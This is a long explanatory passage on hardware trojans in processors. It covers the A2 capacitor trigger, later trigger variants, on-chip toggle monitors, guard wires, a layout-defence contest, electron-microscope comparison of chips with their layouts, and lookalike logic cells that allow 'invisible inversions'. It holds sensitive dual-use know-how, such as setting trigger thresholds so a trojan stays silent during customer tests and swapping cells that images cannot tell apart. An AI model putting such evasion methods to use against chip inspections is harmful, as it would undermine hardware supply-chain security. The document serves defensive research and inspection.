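Chip designers simulate a design thoroughly before they send it to the foundry, so their simulations cannot include a trojan that the foundry adds later. Simulation would be of limited use even to an inspector who had recovered the altered circuit from a finished chip. A digital simulator treats every wire as either 0 or 1 and cannot represent a capacitor that is gradually charging. A circuit simulator can, because it calculates voltages and currents, but Yang and colleagues consider it impractical to simulate a whole processor this way for thousands of clock cycles, which is partly why they had the chip made.

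Testing the finished chip avoids this problem, since the real capacitor charges whether or not anyone has modelled it. But the test has to toggle the right wire fast enough. When Yang and colleagues simulated one benchmark program, about 3% of the processor's wires were almost inactive, which leaves an attacker many to choose from. If the trigger combines several wires, there are many more possibilities to test. A tester who happens to set off the trojan must also notice that the privilege bit has changed.

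Tests for slow signals are unlikely to help either, because they check whether data arrives in time for the next clock tick. The extra gate adds only a small delay to a reset wire, which has no such deadline.

### Ten malicious processors

The manufacturer made the chips in a 65 nm process. Yang and colleagues ran the attack programs on all ten at six temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and both versions of the trojan worked every time. Neither version activated when they ran five ordinary benchmark programs at the same temperatures. Five programs are a small sample of the software a processor might run, though they came from different classes of application and exercised different parts of the chip.

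When connected to a test signal that toggled 120 million times a second, the simpler of two trigger designs fired after 7.4 toggles on average, close to the seven predicted by simulation. The other design used transistors with a thicker insulating layer to reduce leakage and needed about 13 toggles. After the toggling stopped, this second trigger stayed active for only about 5 microseconds on the real chips, compared with 25 in simulation.

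A2 takes up less than 0.08% of the chip's area. That is a cautious upper limit, because the trigger in the published layout measures 6.4 by 2 micrometres, about 0.0006% of the chip's 2.1 square millimetres. Yang and colleagues also designed a purely digital trojan with the same function, which needed 91 cells and about 30 times the area of A2's trigger.

The trojan's power use was too small to measure directly. In simulation, the trigger drew at most 0.5 microwatts, even when the attack program toggled the wire as fast as it could. The whole chip drew 6 milliwatts when idle and up to 24 when running a program, so the trojan accounted for less than 0.01% of the total. The chip drew 19.5 milliwatts during the simpler attack, well within the range of the benchmark programs.

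In simulation, A2 also slows the wire it is connected to by about 1.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), or 0.03% of the 4-nanosecond clock period. The paper prints this as 0.33%, which is about ten times too high. The slowdown is roughly 6% of the wire's own delay, which is less than 20 picoseconds, so an engineer who could time that one wire might notice it. But Yang and colleagues say this would take a high-resolution timing circuit on the chip, which they consider too large and power-hungry to be practical.

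The OR1200 is far simpler than the processors in servers. Yang and colleagues did not build a trojan into a more complex processor, but they expect that such a processor would be easier to attack, because it has more rarely used wires and more registers worth changing. But complex processors also have several copies of the same functional unit, so the attacker can't be sure which copy will carry out a given instruction.

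### Triggers that work only on some chips

Leakage varies from chip to chip and rises steeply with temperature. Yang and colleagues designed their trojan to work despite this variation, because they had few chips and no control over the manufacturing process. Even so, when they slowed the toggling to 10.9 million times a second, the simpler trigger no longer worked on two of the ten chips. Hotter chips generally needed more toggles, and the toggling had to be faster.

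Yang and colleagues point out that a trigger close to its limit might work in the cold but not in the heat, or only on some of the chips in a batch. An attacker at the foundry could exploit this by choosing the limit so that the trojan never goes off at the temperatures a customer is likely to test.

For a company that has received a box of chips from its counterpart, samples that work normally are weak evidence against a trojan of this type. Even if the company somehow guessed the right wire and ran the attack program on 20 chips without effect, the next chip might leak slightly less charge and respond, as might any of the 20 on a colder day.

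Imaging doesn't have this weakness, because the altered masks put the added transistors into every chip. Delayering can therefore reveal the trojan even in a chip whose trigger can never fire.

### What gives A2 away

A complete comparison of chip images with a trustworthy layout file can find the transistors and wires that A2 adds. The images show a trigger where the file has filler cells or empty space, and a gate where the file has an uninterrupted reset wire. New wires have to connect these parts to the rest of the circuit, and in the test chip some of these wires ran through the higher metal layers.

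Yang and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that even delayering the chip and imaging it with an electron microscope offers little hope of finding the malicious gate, because it looks almost identical to all the others. This is a good argument against searching for suspicious-looking gates, but it is less convincing against comparing the images with the layout, where an inspector only has to notice a cell that should not be there. They did not test their claim on images of their own chips.

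The trojan's trigger is about as large as one of the bigger flip-flops in the cell library, so it isn't especially small under a microscope. An inspector is more likely to miss it by leaving out part of the chip than by failing to see it. Attackers find room in the areas that the layout file marks as filler, which inspectors may be tempted to skip because those areas compute nothing.

To shorten the search, Yang and colleagues suggest looking only around flip-flops that matter for security. This should reveal the changed reset connection on the privilege bit, but it might not reveal the trigger, which can be far away because its wires have no timing constraints. The shortcut also depends on knowing which flip-flops an attacker would target, and a modern processor has many.

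### Later capacitor triggers

An attacker can evade a search for A2's particular circuit by using a different one. Guo and colleagues tried to catch such variants with a general model of trojans that work by moving charge. Their software searches a transistor-level description of a chip for capacitors above a minimum size, then checks whether a register that software can control operates the switches around them. On a small microcontroller, it took 5.8 seconds to find every trojan they had inserted, and it raised no false alarms.

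The model depended on the claim that, of four basic ways to arrange two capacitors and their switches, only the one in A2 can build up enough charge. In *Revisiting Capacitor-Based Trojan Design*, Bidmeshki, Subramani and Makris (2019) showed that this was wrong by simulating A2's trigger and five alternatives in a 15 nm process. All six worked, including two that used arrangements Guo and colleagues had declared harmless. In one, Cmain is normally charged, and toggling drains it.

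By their analysis, the software of Guo and colleagues would miss all five alternatives:

| Trigger | How it differs from A2 | Why the software misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Discharging | toggling empties Cmain | arrangement not in the model |
| Series | both capacitors charge together, in a row | arrangement not in the model |
| Charge pump | switches boost the voltage on Cmain | arrangement not in the model |
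| Distributed | several small capacitors replace Cmain | each capacitor is too small |
| Many-phase | several small capacitors, each with its own wire | each capacitor is too small |

These alternatives would not help an attacker much against a full comparison with the layout. They all add transistors and capacitors, and the five need at least as much area as A2's original trigger. An inspector looking for any difference doesn't need to know which design the attacker chose. Recognising a particular type of trojan matters more when the layout file itself is suspect.

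Bidmeshki and colleagues also mention a 2019 design by Kison, Awad, Fyrbiak and Paar that adds no components. It moves existing wires so close together that a signal on one disturbs its neighbour. The researchers used this effect to raise a program's privileges and leak data from an encryption circuit. To detect this design, an inspector would have to compare wire routes as well as cells.

Other designs do without a rarely used wire or malicious software. *SPICED*, a 2024 paper on detecting trojans with language models, describes an extension of A2 called DELTA, which generates its own short pulses and can be attached to any wire. In *Environmental Rate Manipulation Attacks on Power Grid Security* (2025), the capacitor fills up when the voltage from a sensor changes unusually fast, and the payload interferes with a power converter. *SenTrojan* (2026) describes a trigger that responds to the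 frequency, amplitude or waveform of an analog signal and to its duration. A test that only runs programs on the chip would not produce such signals.

### Counting toggles while the chip runs

Since A2 needs a burst of toggles, a chip could be built to detect one. In *R2D2*, Hou, He and colleagues (2018) added a monitor that counts the toggles on selected wires during a fixed period and interrupts the processor if the count reaches a limit. They tested it on their own processor, which runs ARM instructions, and had a chip made in a 130 nm process with both the trojan and the monitor.

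In simulation, they set the limit to 64 toggles within 256 clock cycles, and the monitor raised the alarm before the trojan went off. But their trojan needed 180 toggles, while Yang and colleagues had measured an average of 7 to 14 for the original A2, so the monitor would have missed the original with the same limit.

Hou and colleagues address this problem in a longer version of the work, *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (2018). If a trojan needs n toggles and the monitor's limit is A, they give the following detection rate:

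- 0 if n is no greater than A
- n/A − 1 if n is between A and 2A
- 1 if n is at least 2A

The middle case arises because a burst can begin near the end of one counting period and continue into the next, so that neither count reaches the limit. The limit would have to be three to guarantee catching a trigger that fires after seven toggles. A limit that low would cause more false alarms, but Hou and colleagues consider these tolerable because the processor can pause, check whether its privilege bit has changed, and carry on if it hasn't. They also argue that the defender has the advantage, because a digital counter is exact while the number of toggles A2 needs varies from chip to chip.

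The monitor's other weaknesses are harder to fix. It has to watch the wires the attacker picked, and the defender usually doesn't know which those are. Bidmeshki and colleagues say their many-phase trigger might stay below the limit by spreading the toggles over several wires. The foundry could also disable the monitor while adding the trojan, just as it could disable a built-in self-test.

### Wires that show tampering

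In *T-TER*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) make that last objection to R2D2 and propose a defence whose removal should be noticeable. They surround the most important wires on every side with guard wires, so that a trojan's wire has no free surface to attach to. The guard wires carry no signals when the chip is in use.

Trippel and colleagues tested guard wires on 45 nm layouts of a processor, an encryption circuit and a signal-processing circuit. The guard wires blocked the entire surface of the chosen wires, including those for the privilege bit and the encryption key. Power use and timing changed by less than 1%, though guarding the many key wires took noticeably more routing space. The best earlier defence, filling 95% of the cell area with logic, still left room for A2. A2 needs only 20 of the small slots into which a layout is divided, compared with 1,444 for the digital version.

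An attacker has to remove the guard wires or push them aside, and Trippel and colleagues considered three ways to do this:

- If the attacker deletes a guard wire, a simple test shows that it no longer conducts.
- If the attacker moves a whole set of guard wires elsewhere, the electrical interference between them and the protected wires changes.
- If the attacker bends a guard wire around the new connection, it becomes longer or gains extra corners.

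The bend is the hardest to detect. In the lowest metal layers it may add as little as 0.28 micrometres to the wire's length, which delays a signal by about 1.8 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a thousandth of a picosecond). Engineers can look for it by sending a pulse down the wire and timing the reflection. The best published instruments have an error of 2.6 femtoseconds per measurement, which is larger than the delay, so engineers need to repeat the measurement. In simulations of a wire 100 micrometres long, 24 measurements were enough to detect the smallest bend with 99% confidence.

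With this approach, the company in the opening example could test the same chip that the counterpart's agent uses. But the evidence so far comes from layouts and simulations, not from a manufactured chip. The designer must include the guard wires and a way to reach them from outside the chip, so a company that receives an existing type of chip can't add them later. The guard wires also protect only the wires that the designer marked as important and wires closely connected to those.

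### A contest between defenders and attackers

For *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues tested layout defences by organising a contest in which people tried to attack them. The contest ran from October 2022 to March 2023, and the attackers continued to improve their methods until November 2023. Most studies of layout defences instead measure how much free space is left and infer how hard an attack would be.

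The defenders received layouts of six cryptographic circuits in a freely available 7 nm design kit and had to make them harder to alter, while still following the manufacturing rules. Of the 14 teams that registered, four got through the qualifying round. They shrank the layouts, added useful logic and moved cells to break up the gaps. Three specialists then tried to insert 36 trojans, six per circuit, designed to leak data, cause errors or waste power. A2 was not among them, although the organisers used its size to set how large a gap counted as dangerous. Neither side could use filler cells, since an attacker can remove them.

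The defences made the work considerably harder. During the contest, the attackers' most aggressive method fitted every trojan into every layout, but the resulting layouts usually broke manufacturing rules, so a foundry probably couldn't produce chips from them. Against the final layouts of the three best teams, only 1 of 108 attempts broke no rules, compared with 18 using the improved methods. Many of the other layouts had so few errors that an engineer could correct them by hand. Including these, Knechtel and colleagues estimate that 45% of the attempts would succeed with the contest methods and 84% with the improved ones.

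In the contest, the winning team closed every dangerous gap in one circuit, but the attackers still inserted a trojan that leaked data, without breaking any manufacturing rules. They made room by removing unnecessary parts and rearranging others. Earlier threat models had largely ruled out such rearranging, but the automated part of each attempt took only tens of minutes.

The organisers helped the attackers by telling them which registers held sensitive data and how fast the circuit had to run, which a real attacker might have to work out from the layout. Nobody manufactured the altered chips, and the attackers did not try to hide their changes from later inspection. Knechtel and colleagues accept that imaging can detect added trojans, but note that this gets harder with each new generation of chips.

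A dense layout could still help an inspector even if it does not stop the attack. A2 fits into a gap without changing the cells around it. If no gap is large enough, the attacker has to move or remove other cells to make room, and each change is another difference between the chip and its layout file.

*TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) aims to make such clearing riskier for the attacker by adding gates that work correctly only with a secret key, which a trusted party loads after manufacture. Without the key, the foundry can't fully understand the circuit and is more likely to damage it when removing parts. In the paper's tests, these gates combined with a dense layout withstood the contest's trojans and several known methods of guessing the key.

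## Four chips compared with their layouts under an electron microscope

Yang and colleagues doubted that anyone could find A2's extra gate in microscope images, but they did not test this on their own chips. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. A red team created small differences between the chips and their layout files. A blue team then photographed the chips with an electron microscope and found 37 of the 40 differences. All three that it missed were on the chip with the smallest features. The researchers published their images, software and a simplified version of the layout files, so other groups can repeat the search.

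### Ten differences on each chip

Thorben Moos, one of the researchers, had designed the chips during a doctorate at Ruhr University Bochum, and foundries had made them in 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. Nobody could add a trojan to the finished chips, so Moos altered the layout files instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023). If a chip contains a NAND gate where the altered file lists a filler cell, the blue team sees the same mismatch as if a foundry had put a gate where the designer wanted filler.

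The red team picked ten random positions in each chip's layout file and swapped the cell at each for another of the same size. Four of the changes imitated an added cell, with filler in the file and logic on the chip. The other six imitated a replaced cell, with one kind of logic in the file and another on the chip. An early slide from Puschner and colleagues' talk reverses these numbers, but the results later in the talk show four additions and six replacements, which agrees with the description of the published dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*. Dorschel and colleagues, who reanalysed the images in 2026, also count six replaced cells per chip.

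The blue team was therefore looking for 40 cells among 3,410,580, or about one in 85,000. Members of both teams wrote the paper, but the blue team did not know in advance what the red team had changed or where.

### Photographing the cells from below

The blue team started from the back of the chip, where only plain silicon covers the cells. Starting from the top would have required stripping off all the metal layers to reach them.

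The team removed material from the back of the chip with a computer-controlled milling machine, then etched away the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide, an alkaline solution. The solution dissolves silicon much faster than it dissolves the glass-like insulation around the transistors, so the etching slows sharply when it reaches the cells.

The chip then went into the SEM. In the pictures, the insulating trenches that separate the transistors look grey between the bright vias, and the silicon looks dark. The metal wires are hidden behind this layer.

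One picture covers a tiny part of the chip, so the microscope took several thousand, each overlapping its neighbours by 10%. A program called MIST matched the overlaps to position each picture. Together, the images and layout files take up about 300 gigabytes.

### Lining up the pictures with the layout

Next, the blue team had to match each cell in the layout file to its place in the pictures. A picture taken from behind is a mirror image, and it can also be rotated by a quarter turn. Flipping, rotating and scaling the layout was not enough, because small stitching errors had distorted the assembled picture into a slight trapezoid.

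The team located the four corners of the chip in the picture and calculated a perspective transformation, which can map a rectangle onto a trapezoid. It has the form

x′ = (a·x + b·y + c) / (g·x + h·y + 1)

y′ = (d·x + e·y + f) / (g·x + h·y + 1)

Here x and y are a point's coordinates in the layout, and x′ and y′ are its coordinates in the picture. The formula has eight unknown constants, a to h. Each corner gives two equations, so the four corners determine all eight.

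Small offsets remained after this step, so emsec's *ChipSuite*, the software behind the experiment, includes a table of corrections. The user records how far the cell outlines are from the visible cells in about every fifth picture, and the program interpolates between these values. If an outline is slightly off, the program also cuts out part of the neighbouring cell, which makes the later comparison less reliable.

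### One search for added cells and another for replaced cells

To find added cells, the software looks for vias where the layout file lists filler. Logic cells need vias to connect their transistors, while these filler cells contain practically none. The software first reduces the noise in the image and keeps only the pixels above a certain brightness. It then looks for spots of the right size and checks that each has enough contrast and the shading expected of a via. A filler cell with vias counts as suspicious.

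Replaced cells need a different approach, template matching, because both the expected cell and its replacement contain vias. The blue team's software uses a picture of one cell of each type as a template and calculates how closely every other cell with the same label resembles it. A NOR gate that the file labels as a NAND gate should match the NAND template poorly. Some cell types look too similar for this comparison to be reliable, so for these the software compares only the positions of their vias.

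The method takes its templates from the inspected chip, so it needs neither a golden chip nor a drawing of the inside of each cell. The layout file only has to give the position, outline and type of every cell. The published layout files contain nothing else, and even the cell type names are anonymized. A counterpart who wants to protect a design could give an inspector such a file. The inspector could check whether the cells match the file, but could not tell what circuit they form.

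When the templates come from the same chip, the software also needs at least two cells of a type to compare. Dorschel and colleagues' figures include cell types that occur only once on the 40 nm chip and on the 28 nm chip. An inspector would have to check these cells by eye, against a drawing from the foundry's cell library or against another chip known to contain the same type.

### What the blue team found

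| Process | Cells | Area examined (mm²) | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False positives | Imaging time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 |
| Total | 3,410,580 | 5.95 | 16 of 16 | 21 of 24 | 517 | 146 |

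The computer analysis took another two to five hours per chip. Walendy, e7p and Becker say in *Unlocking Hardware Security*, a later talk on the experiment, that ordinary computers are enough for this step once a laboratory has taken the pictures.

Added cells were easier to find. The blue team found all 16 with only 21 false positives, none of them on the 90 and 65 nm chips. Yang and colleagues had A2 made in a 65 nm process. Its trigger sits in unused space and its transistors need contacts, so the search for vias would probably flag it. However, the software searches only inside the outlines listed in the file, so if the designer left a gap empty instead of putting a filler cell there, an inspector would have to add that gap to the search.

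The results for replaced cells come from small samples. The blue team found all 18 on the three older chips, but a method that catches only 85% of replacements would still find all 18 about one time in twenty. The team found three of six on the 28 nm chip, which is compatible with a true detection rate from about 12% to 88%.

Puschner and colleagues suggest that a better microscope, which would produce less noisy images, or software that handles poor images better could improve the result at 28 nm. The imaging times fit this explanation, since the team spent about 50 hours per square millimetre on the 40 nm chip but only 37 on the 28 nm chip, whose smaller cells needed more detail. But better images may not be enough, because the 2026 reanalysis found pairs of cells that are hard to tell apart even without noise.

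The 90 nm chip had the highest false positive rate, about 300 per million cells, followed by the 28 nm chip with 245, the 40 nm chip with 16 and the 65 nm chip with 11. A laboratory therefore can't predict its false positive rate from the process generation alone. The rate also depends on how similar the cells are, the quality of the images and the thresholds the team chooses. A stricter threshold flags more altered cells but also more unaltered ones.

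Dust and debris affected 161 cells. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can cover a whole row, and the researchers recommend working in a clean room. A reviewer can easily recognise dust in the pictures but can't see what is underneath it. Imaging a second chip solves this problem if the trojan is in the masks, because dust is unlikely to land in the same place twice. At the rate in the experiment, dust would hide about 47,000 of a billion cells on one chip, but only about two of those same cells on a second chip.

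### How close the test came to a real trojan

The red team changed single cells in random places, and the changes did nothing. A working trojan usually involves several cells, and an inspector only has to notice one of them. If an inspector had an independent 50% chance of catching each replaced cell, an attacker who replaced three would escape detection one time in eight. Larger additions are even easier to find. The purely digital version of A2, for example, needed 91 cells.

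A real attacker who knows how inspectors work would choose replacements that resemble the original cells rather than pick cells at random. The chances of missing each cell would then be neither 50% nor independent, so the experiment measures how well the method finds changes that were not chosen to evade inspection.

The researchers also evaluated only the area of each chip with standard cells (Tupe, 2023, *German Researchers Devise New Method to Detect Manipulations in Chips*). Processors also contain large blocks of memory and analog circuits such as clock generators, which designers don't usually build from standard cells. An inspector could compare the repeated cells of a memory block with one another in much the same way, but the researchers didn't measure a detection rate for them.

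### The wiring above the cells

A picture from the back shows which cells a chip contains, but not how the metal layers connect them. An attacker who only cuts, moves or reconnects wires leaves every cell in place, so the trojan by Kison and co-authors, which only moves existing wires, would not appear in such pictures. Many designs also include spare cells, which engineers scatter over the chip for late repairs. A foundry could change the circuit by connecting some of them, without adding or replacing a cell. Dopant changes are also a problem because the method relies on shapes, although an inspector can search for some of them with passive voltage contrast.

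To check the wiring, inspectors usually delayer the chip from the front, beginning with the top metal layer. Dorschel and colleagues consider this harder and more expensive than preparing the back, because each layer combines several materials. Metal and insulation wear away at different speeds. If the surface becomes uneven, one picture can show parts of two layers. A technician who removes too much destroys connections before they are photographed.

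The pictures are also harder to analyse. Software can describe a via as a point, but it has to trace the whole outline of a wire. A few wrong pixels may make two separate wires look joined or one wire look split.

*SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) adapted a general image-recognition model from Meta to this task, using pictures of 48 metal layers from 14 chips made with 200 to 20 nm processes. The error rate counts mistakes that would change the circuit, such as false connections, breaks, missing wires and wires that do not exist. When trained on seven of the chips and tested on the other seven, the model had an error rate of 5.53%, compared with 22.25% for the best earlier method the team could reproduce. When trained on pictures from all 14 chips, it had an error rate of 0.62% on other pictures of the same chips.

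This is a large improvement, and a laboratory no longer has to adjust its software by hand for every layer of every chip. But if 0.62% is roughly the number of errors per wire, a layer with a million wires would still have about 6,000 errors. An inspector with a trustworthy layout file can check each disagreement against the picture, but someone reconstructing an unknown circuit has no layout to compare with the picture.

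A layout recovered from pictures of the metal contains no transistors, but commercial design tools expect them. *Comparing Circuit Connectivity Between All-Metal GDS Layouts* describes how Harris, Larson and colleagues extended these tools at Sandia National Laboratories to compare which pieces of metal are connected. Comparing connections avoids false positives from wires that are a little wider or narrower than the designer drew them. However, it would miss the trojan by Kison and co-authors, which moves wires without changing what they connect. To catch it, an inspector also has to compare the routes of the wires.

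Engineers can also reach the metal from the back of the chip. In *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025) recommend this for 10 nm chips, whose lowest metal layers are extremely thin and uniform. They first grind the silicon to less than 5 micrometres and use voltage contrast to map the wells. Xenon difluoride gas then removes the remaining silicon down to the insulating trenches. A beam of argon ions strips away the layers beyond, and the ultraviolet light this gives off shows when the beam has reached the next layer.

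With this method, an inspector could examine the cells and the wiring on the same chip. But the gas also destroys the transistors and leaves only the trenches between them, so the inspector has to take any pictures of the transistors first.

### From one square millimetre to an AI processor

On the 28 nm chip, which had the most cells, the blue team examined less than 1 mm². The processors that run AI agents have hundreds of times that area. Nvidia's Rubin, announced in January 2026, consists of two connected dies of around 800 mm² each, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026). Together they contain 336 billion transistors. Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* describes both dies as reticle-limited, meaning they are about as large as a foundry can print in one exposure.

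The 28 nm chip took 36 hours for 0.962 mm². At that rate, one 800 mm² die would take

800 × 36 / 0.962 ≈ 30,000 hours

That is about three and a half years of continuous work per die for one microscope, or seven years for both Rubin dies. This estimate covers only the layer with the cells. Rubin's features are also much smaller than those of a 28 nm chip, so the images need finer pixels. Halving the pixel width quadruples the number of pixels, which also quadruples the imaging time if each pixel takes equally long.

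If the trojan is in the masks, and so in every chip made from them, 100 laboratories could share the work by each opening a different chip and photographing a different hundredth of the area. They would finish the cell layer of one die design in less than two weeks, but they would need 100 chips and 100 suitable microscopes.

### Microscopes with 91 beams

A faster microscope makes more difference. An ordinary SEM has one electron beam, while the MultiSEM 506 from the German company ZEISS uses 91 at once. ZEISS says in *Speed revolution* that it takes about six hours to image a square centimetre at a pixel size of 3.5 nanometres. At that rate, an 800 mm² die would take about 48 hours per layer.

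| Equipment | One layer of an 800 mm² die | One layer of both Rubin dies |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of the 28 nm experiment | 30,000 hours | 60,000 hours |
| MultiSEM 506, 3.5 nm pixels | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| MultiSEM 506, pixels half as wide | 192 hours | 384 hours |

The last row assumes that the microscope could resolve such small pixels and would spend the same time on each. The six-hour figure comes from the manufacturer and covers only the imaging. Still, the MultiSEM is more than 600 times as fast as the blue team's microscope on the 28 nm chip. The newer MultiSEM 706 produces more than three terabytes of data per hour, according to ZEISS, about twice as much as the 506. ZEISS names reverse engineering as one of its uses, and DiBattista and colleagues photographed the layers of their 10 nm chip with a MultiSEM.

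With such equipment, imaging time no longer rules out a full inspection. If a die had 15 metal layers and each took 48 hours, a MultiSEM 506 could photograph them all in 30 days. The upper layers would take less time because their wires are wider. At 1.5 terabytes an hour, the pictures would fill about 1,000 terabytes, more than 3,000 times the size of the blue team's dataset.

Preparing the chip may then become the slowest step. Gehrmann and colleagues estimate that preparation and imaging together can take weeks to months, even for the older and smaller chips that researchers usually study. On a large die, a technician has to keep each layer even over a much larger area, and a mistake can ruin the sample.

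Foundries already inspect their wafers with electron beams during production, but a customer who suspects the foundry of inserting a trojan cannot rely on the results, because the foundry owns the machines and keeps the records. The machines look for manufacturing defects, and they also have technical limits. Semiconductor Engineering's *E-beam inspection proves essential for advanced nodes* (2025) explains that they are slow and image mainly the surface, so foundries have to combine them with faster optical inspection. Slightly warped wafers can also put parts of the picture out of focus and hide a defect.

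### False alarms in a billion cells

Faster imaging does not reduce the number of false positives. The blue team's software wrongly flagged 360 of about 1.47 million cells on the 28 nm chip. At the same rate, it would wrongly flag about 245,000 cells in a billion. Rubin probably has more than a billion cells. Even if only a tenth of its transistors were in standard cells, with 20 transistors in each, it would have about 1.7 billion cells, and the software would produce more than 400,000 false positives.

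People could still review 245,000 alarms. At ten seconds per picture, one person would need about 680 hours, or 17 working weeks, and a small team could finish in a month. The 65 nm chip's rate would produce only about 10,500 alarms, which one person could check in less than a week. The real number for a modern processor could lie outside this range, because nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a chip of that size and process generation.

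Missed cells are a more serious problem because a reviewer sees only the cells the software flags. On the 28 nm chip, the software missed half of the replaced cells, and a reviewer who checked all 360 false positives would not have found any of those. To find them, the blue team would have had to lower its threshold and accept more alarms, take better pictures, or compare the cells differently.

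## Logic cells that look alike but compute opposite results

The blue team missed three of the six replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, and Puschner and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was noisy pictures or the cells themselves. A better microscope can reduce noise, but it will not help if two types of cell look the same even in a perfect picture. When Ruhr University Bochum announced the experiment in 2023, Steffen Becker, one of the researchers, hoped that machine learning would find the changes the team had missed on the smallest chips.

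In March 2026, Dorschel and colleagues published a new analysis of the same pictures. In all four cell libraries, they found cells that compute different functions but are very hard, sometimes impossible, to tell apart in pictures of this kind. They then used such cells to design a backdoor for a processor.

### Measuring how alike two cells look

A picture of a cell may contain dust, noise or a blurred via, so two cells of the same type rarely look identical. Dorschel and colleagues therefore built an average for each type. They turned all the cells to the same orientation, picked up to 50 examples of each type at random and recorded the positions of their vias. Their software shifted the examples until as many vias as possible lined up. It kept a via only if it appeared in most of the examples, which removed specks that looked like vias. The researchers checked each average by eye and had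 to redo fewer than one in ten.

To compare two types, the software lays one average over the other and again looks for the best fit. Two vias match if the distance between them is less than half the smallest feature spacing of the process. If the cells have a and b vias, and m of them match, the similarity is

m / (a + b − m)

The paper's example compares two versions of an OR gate, one with 13 vias and one with 15. Twelve vias match, leaving one unmatched in the first version and three in the second. Counting each matched pair once gives 16 vias in total, so the similarity is 12/16 = 0.75. The paper reports 1 minus the similarity, which is 0.25 in this example, so a score of 0 means that two patterns are identical.

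Dorschel and colleagues compared only cells of equal width, because a wider cell would not fit into the gap left by a narrower one. They also ignored pairs that compute the same function, such as the two OR gates, since swapping those would not change the circuit's logic.

### Pairs with identical patterns

| Process | Mean similarity | Pairs with identical via patterns | Cells of these types on the chip |
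|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 (XOR and XNOR) | 8,298 (1.8%) |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | none | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 (constant 1 and constant 0) | 31 (0.003%) |
| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 (four of inverter and buffer, one of XOR and XNOR) | 9,631 (0.7%) |

In each of these pairs, one cell computes the opposite of the other. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs 1 when they are equal. An inverter flips its input, while a buffer passes it on unchanged. The two cells in the 40 nm pair have no input, and one always supplies a 1 and the other a 0. Dorschel and colleagues call swaps between such cells "invisible inversions".

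Most pairs of cells are easy to distinguish, even at 28 nm, but an attacker can choose the most similar pair in the library, so the mean similarity is a poor measure of the risk. At 28 nm, the five most similar pairs after the identical ones have a similarity of 0.99, a difference of about one via. The 65 nm library has no identical pair, but its closest XOR and XNOR cells have a similarity of 0.97.

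The number of identical pairs is also a poor guide to an attacker's opportunities. The 28 nm library has five times as many pairs as the 90 nm library, yet cells from such pairs make up a larger share of the 90 nm chip. On the 40 nm chip, an attacker would have only 31 cells to choose from, and few of them may matter for security. The true number of pairs could be higher in every library, because the pictures show only cell types the chip's designer used. A foundry's library usually contains others, which an attacker could use as replacements.

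Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalikes to become more common as features shrink, because tighter layouts lead to more regular cells. Their evidence for this is thin. Mean similarity hardly changes between 90 and 40 nm, and the 40 nm library has the fewest highly similar pairs. The whole increase comes from one 28 nm library, and another library at that size might have far fewer or far more lookalikes. They also cite a study of a 55 nm library by Liu and others, who found many similar cells but no identical via patterns. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for the processes used to make current AI processors.

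### How often software misses a swap

Dorschel and colleagues also used the averages to search for replaced cells. Their software compares each cell on the chip with the averages and raises an alarm if another type fits much better than the one named in the layout file. A speck of noise should rarely cause an alarm, because it makes the cell fit every type slightly worse.

If two cell types have identical averages, the software cannot distinguish them. An inspector can set it to flag every cell of both types, but this produces thousands of alarms that the inspector cannot resolve from the pictures. If the inspector sets it to accept them all instead, it will miss every swap between the two types.

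To measure the false negative rate for a pair, the researchers compared every cell of both types with both averages and counted how often the software would have accepted the wrong label. They did this for the ten most similar pairs in each library:

- At 90 nm, the software missed almost no swaps except those within the identical pair. The template matching of 2023 failed on nearly all ten pairs.
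- At 65 nm, it missed about 20% of swaps or fewer for eight pairs, and about half for the other two.
- At 40 nm, neither the new software nor the older methods could separate the two constant cells. The new software did better than the older methods on all but one of the other pairs.
- At 28 nm, it missed most swaps within the five identical pairs but did much better on the next five.

They then repeated the 2023 search for replaced cells:

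| Process | Found in 2023 | Found by the new method | False positives in 2023 | False positives with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 11 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 343 | 91 |

The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed at 28 nm. It used the same pictures, so those misses must have come largely from the way the older software compared cells. Although the pictures were noisy, they contained enough information to tell the cells apart.

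The perfect score is less impressive because the 2023 results were already public, so this test, unlike the original, was not blind. The red team's random changes also included few, if any, swaps within an identical-looking pair, because fewer than 1% of the cells on the 28 nm chip belong to such a pair and the random replacement would also have to be the cell's partner.

The false positives at 65 nm came partly from bright flaws in the images, which the software mistook for vias. Reviewing 5,000 alarms at ten seconds each takes about 14 hours. At the same alarm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce nearly nine million alarms, which would take 24,000 hours to review. Template matching had only six false positives on the same chip, and Dorschel and colleagues recommend treating the methods as complementary. On an unknown chip, running both methods and reviewing every alarm is safer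 than choosing the one with fewer alarms, because that method may also be missing replaced cells.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's evaluation committee confirmed that the published software and data reproduce the paper's results (*Accepted Artifacts*, 2026).

### A processor that grants every request

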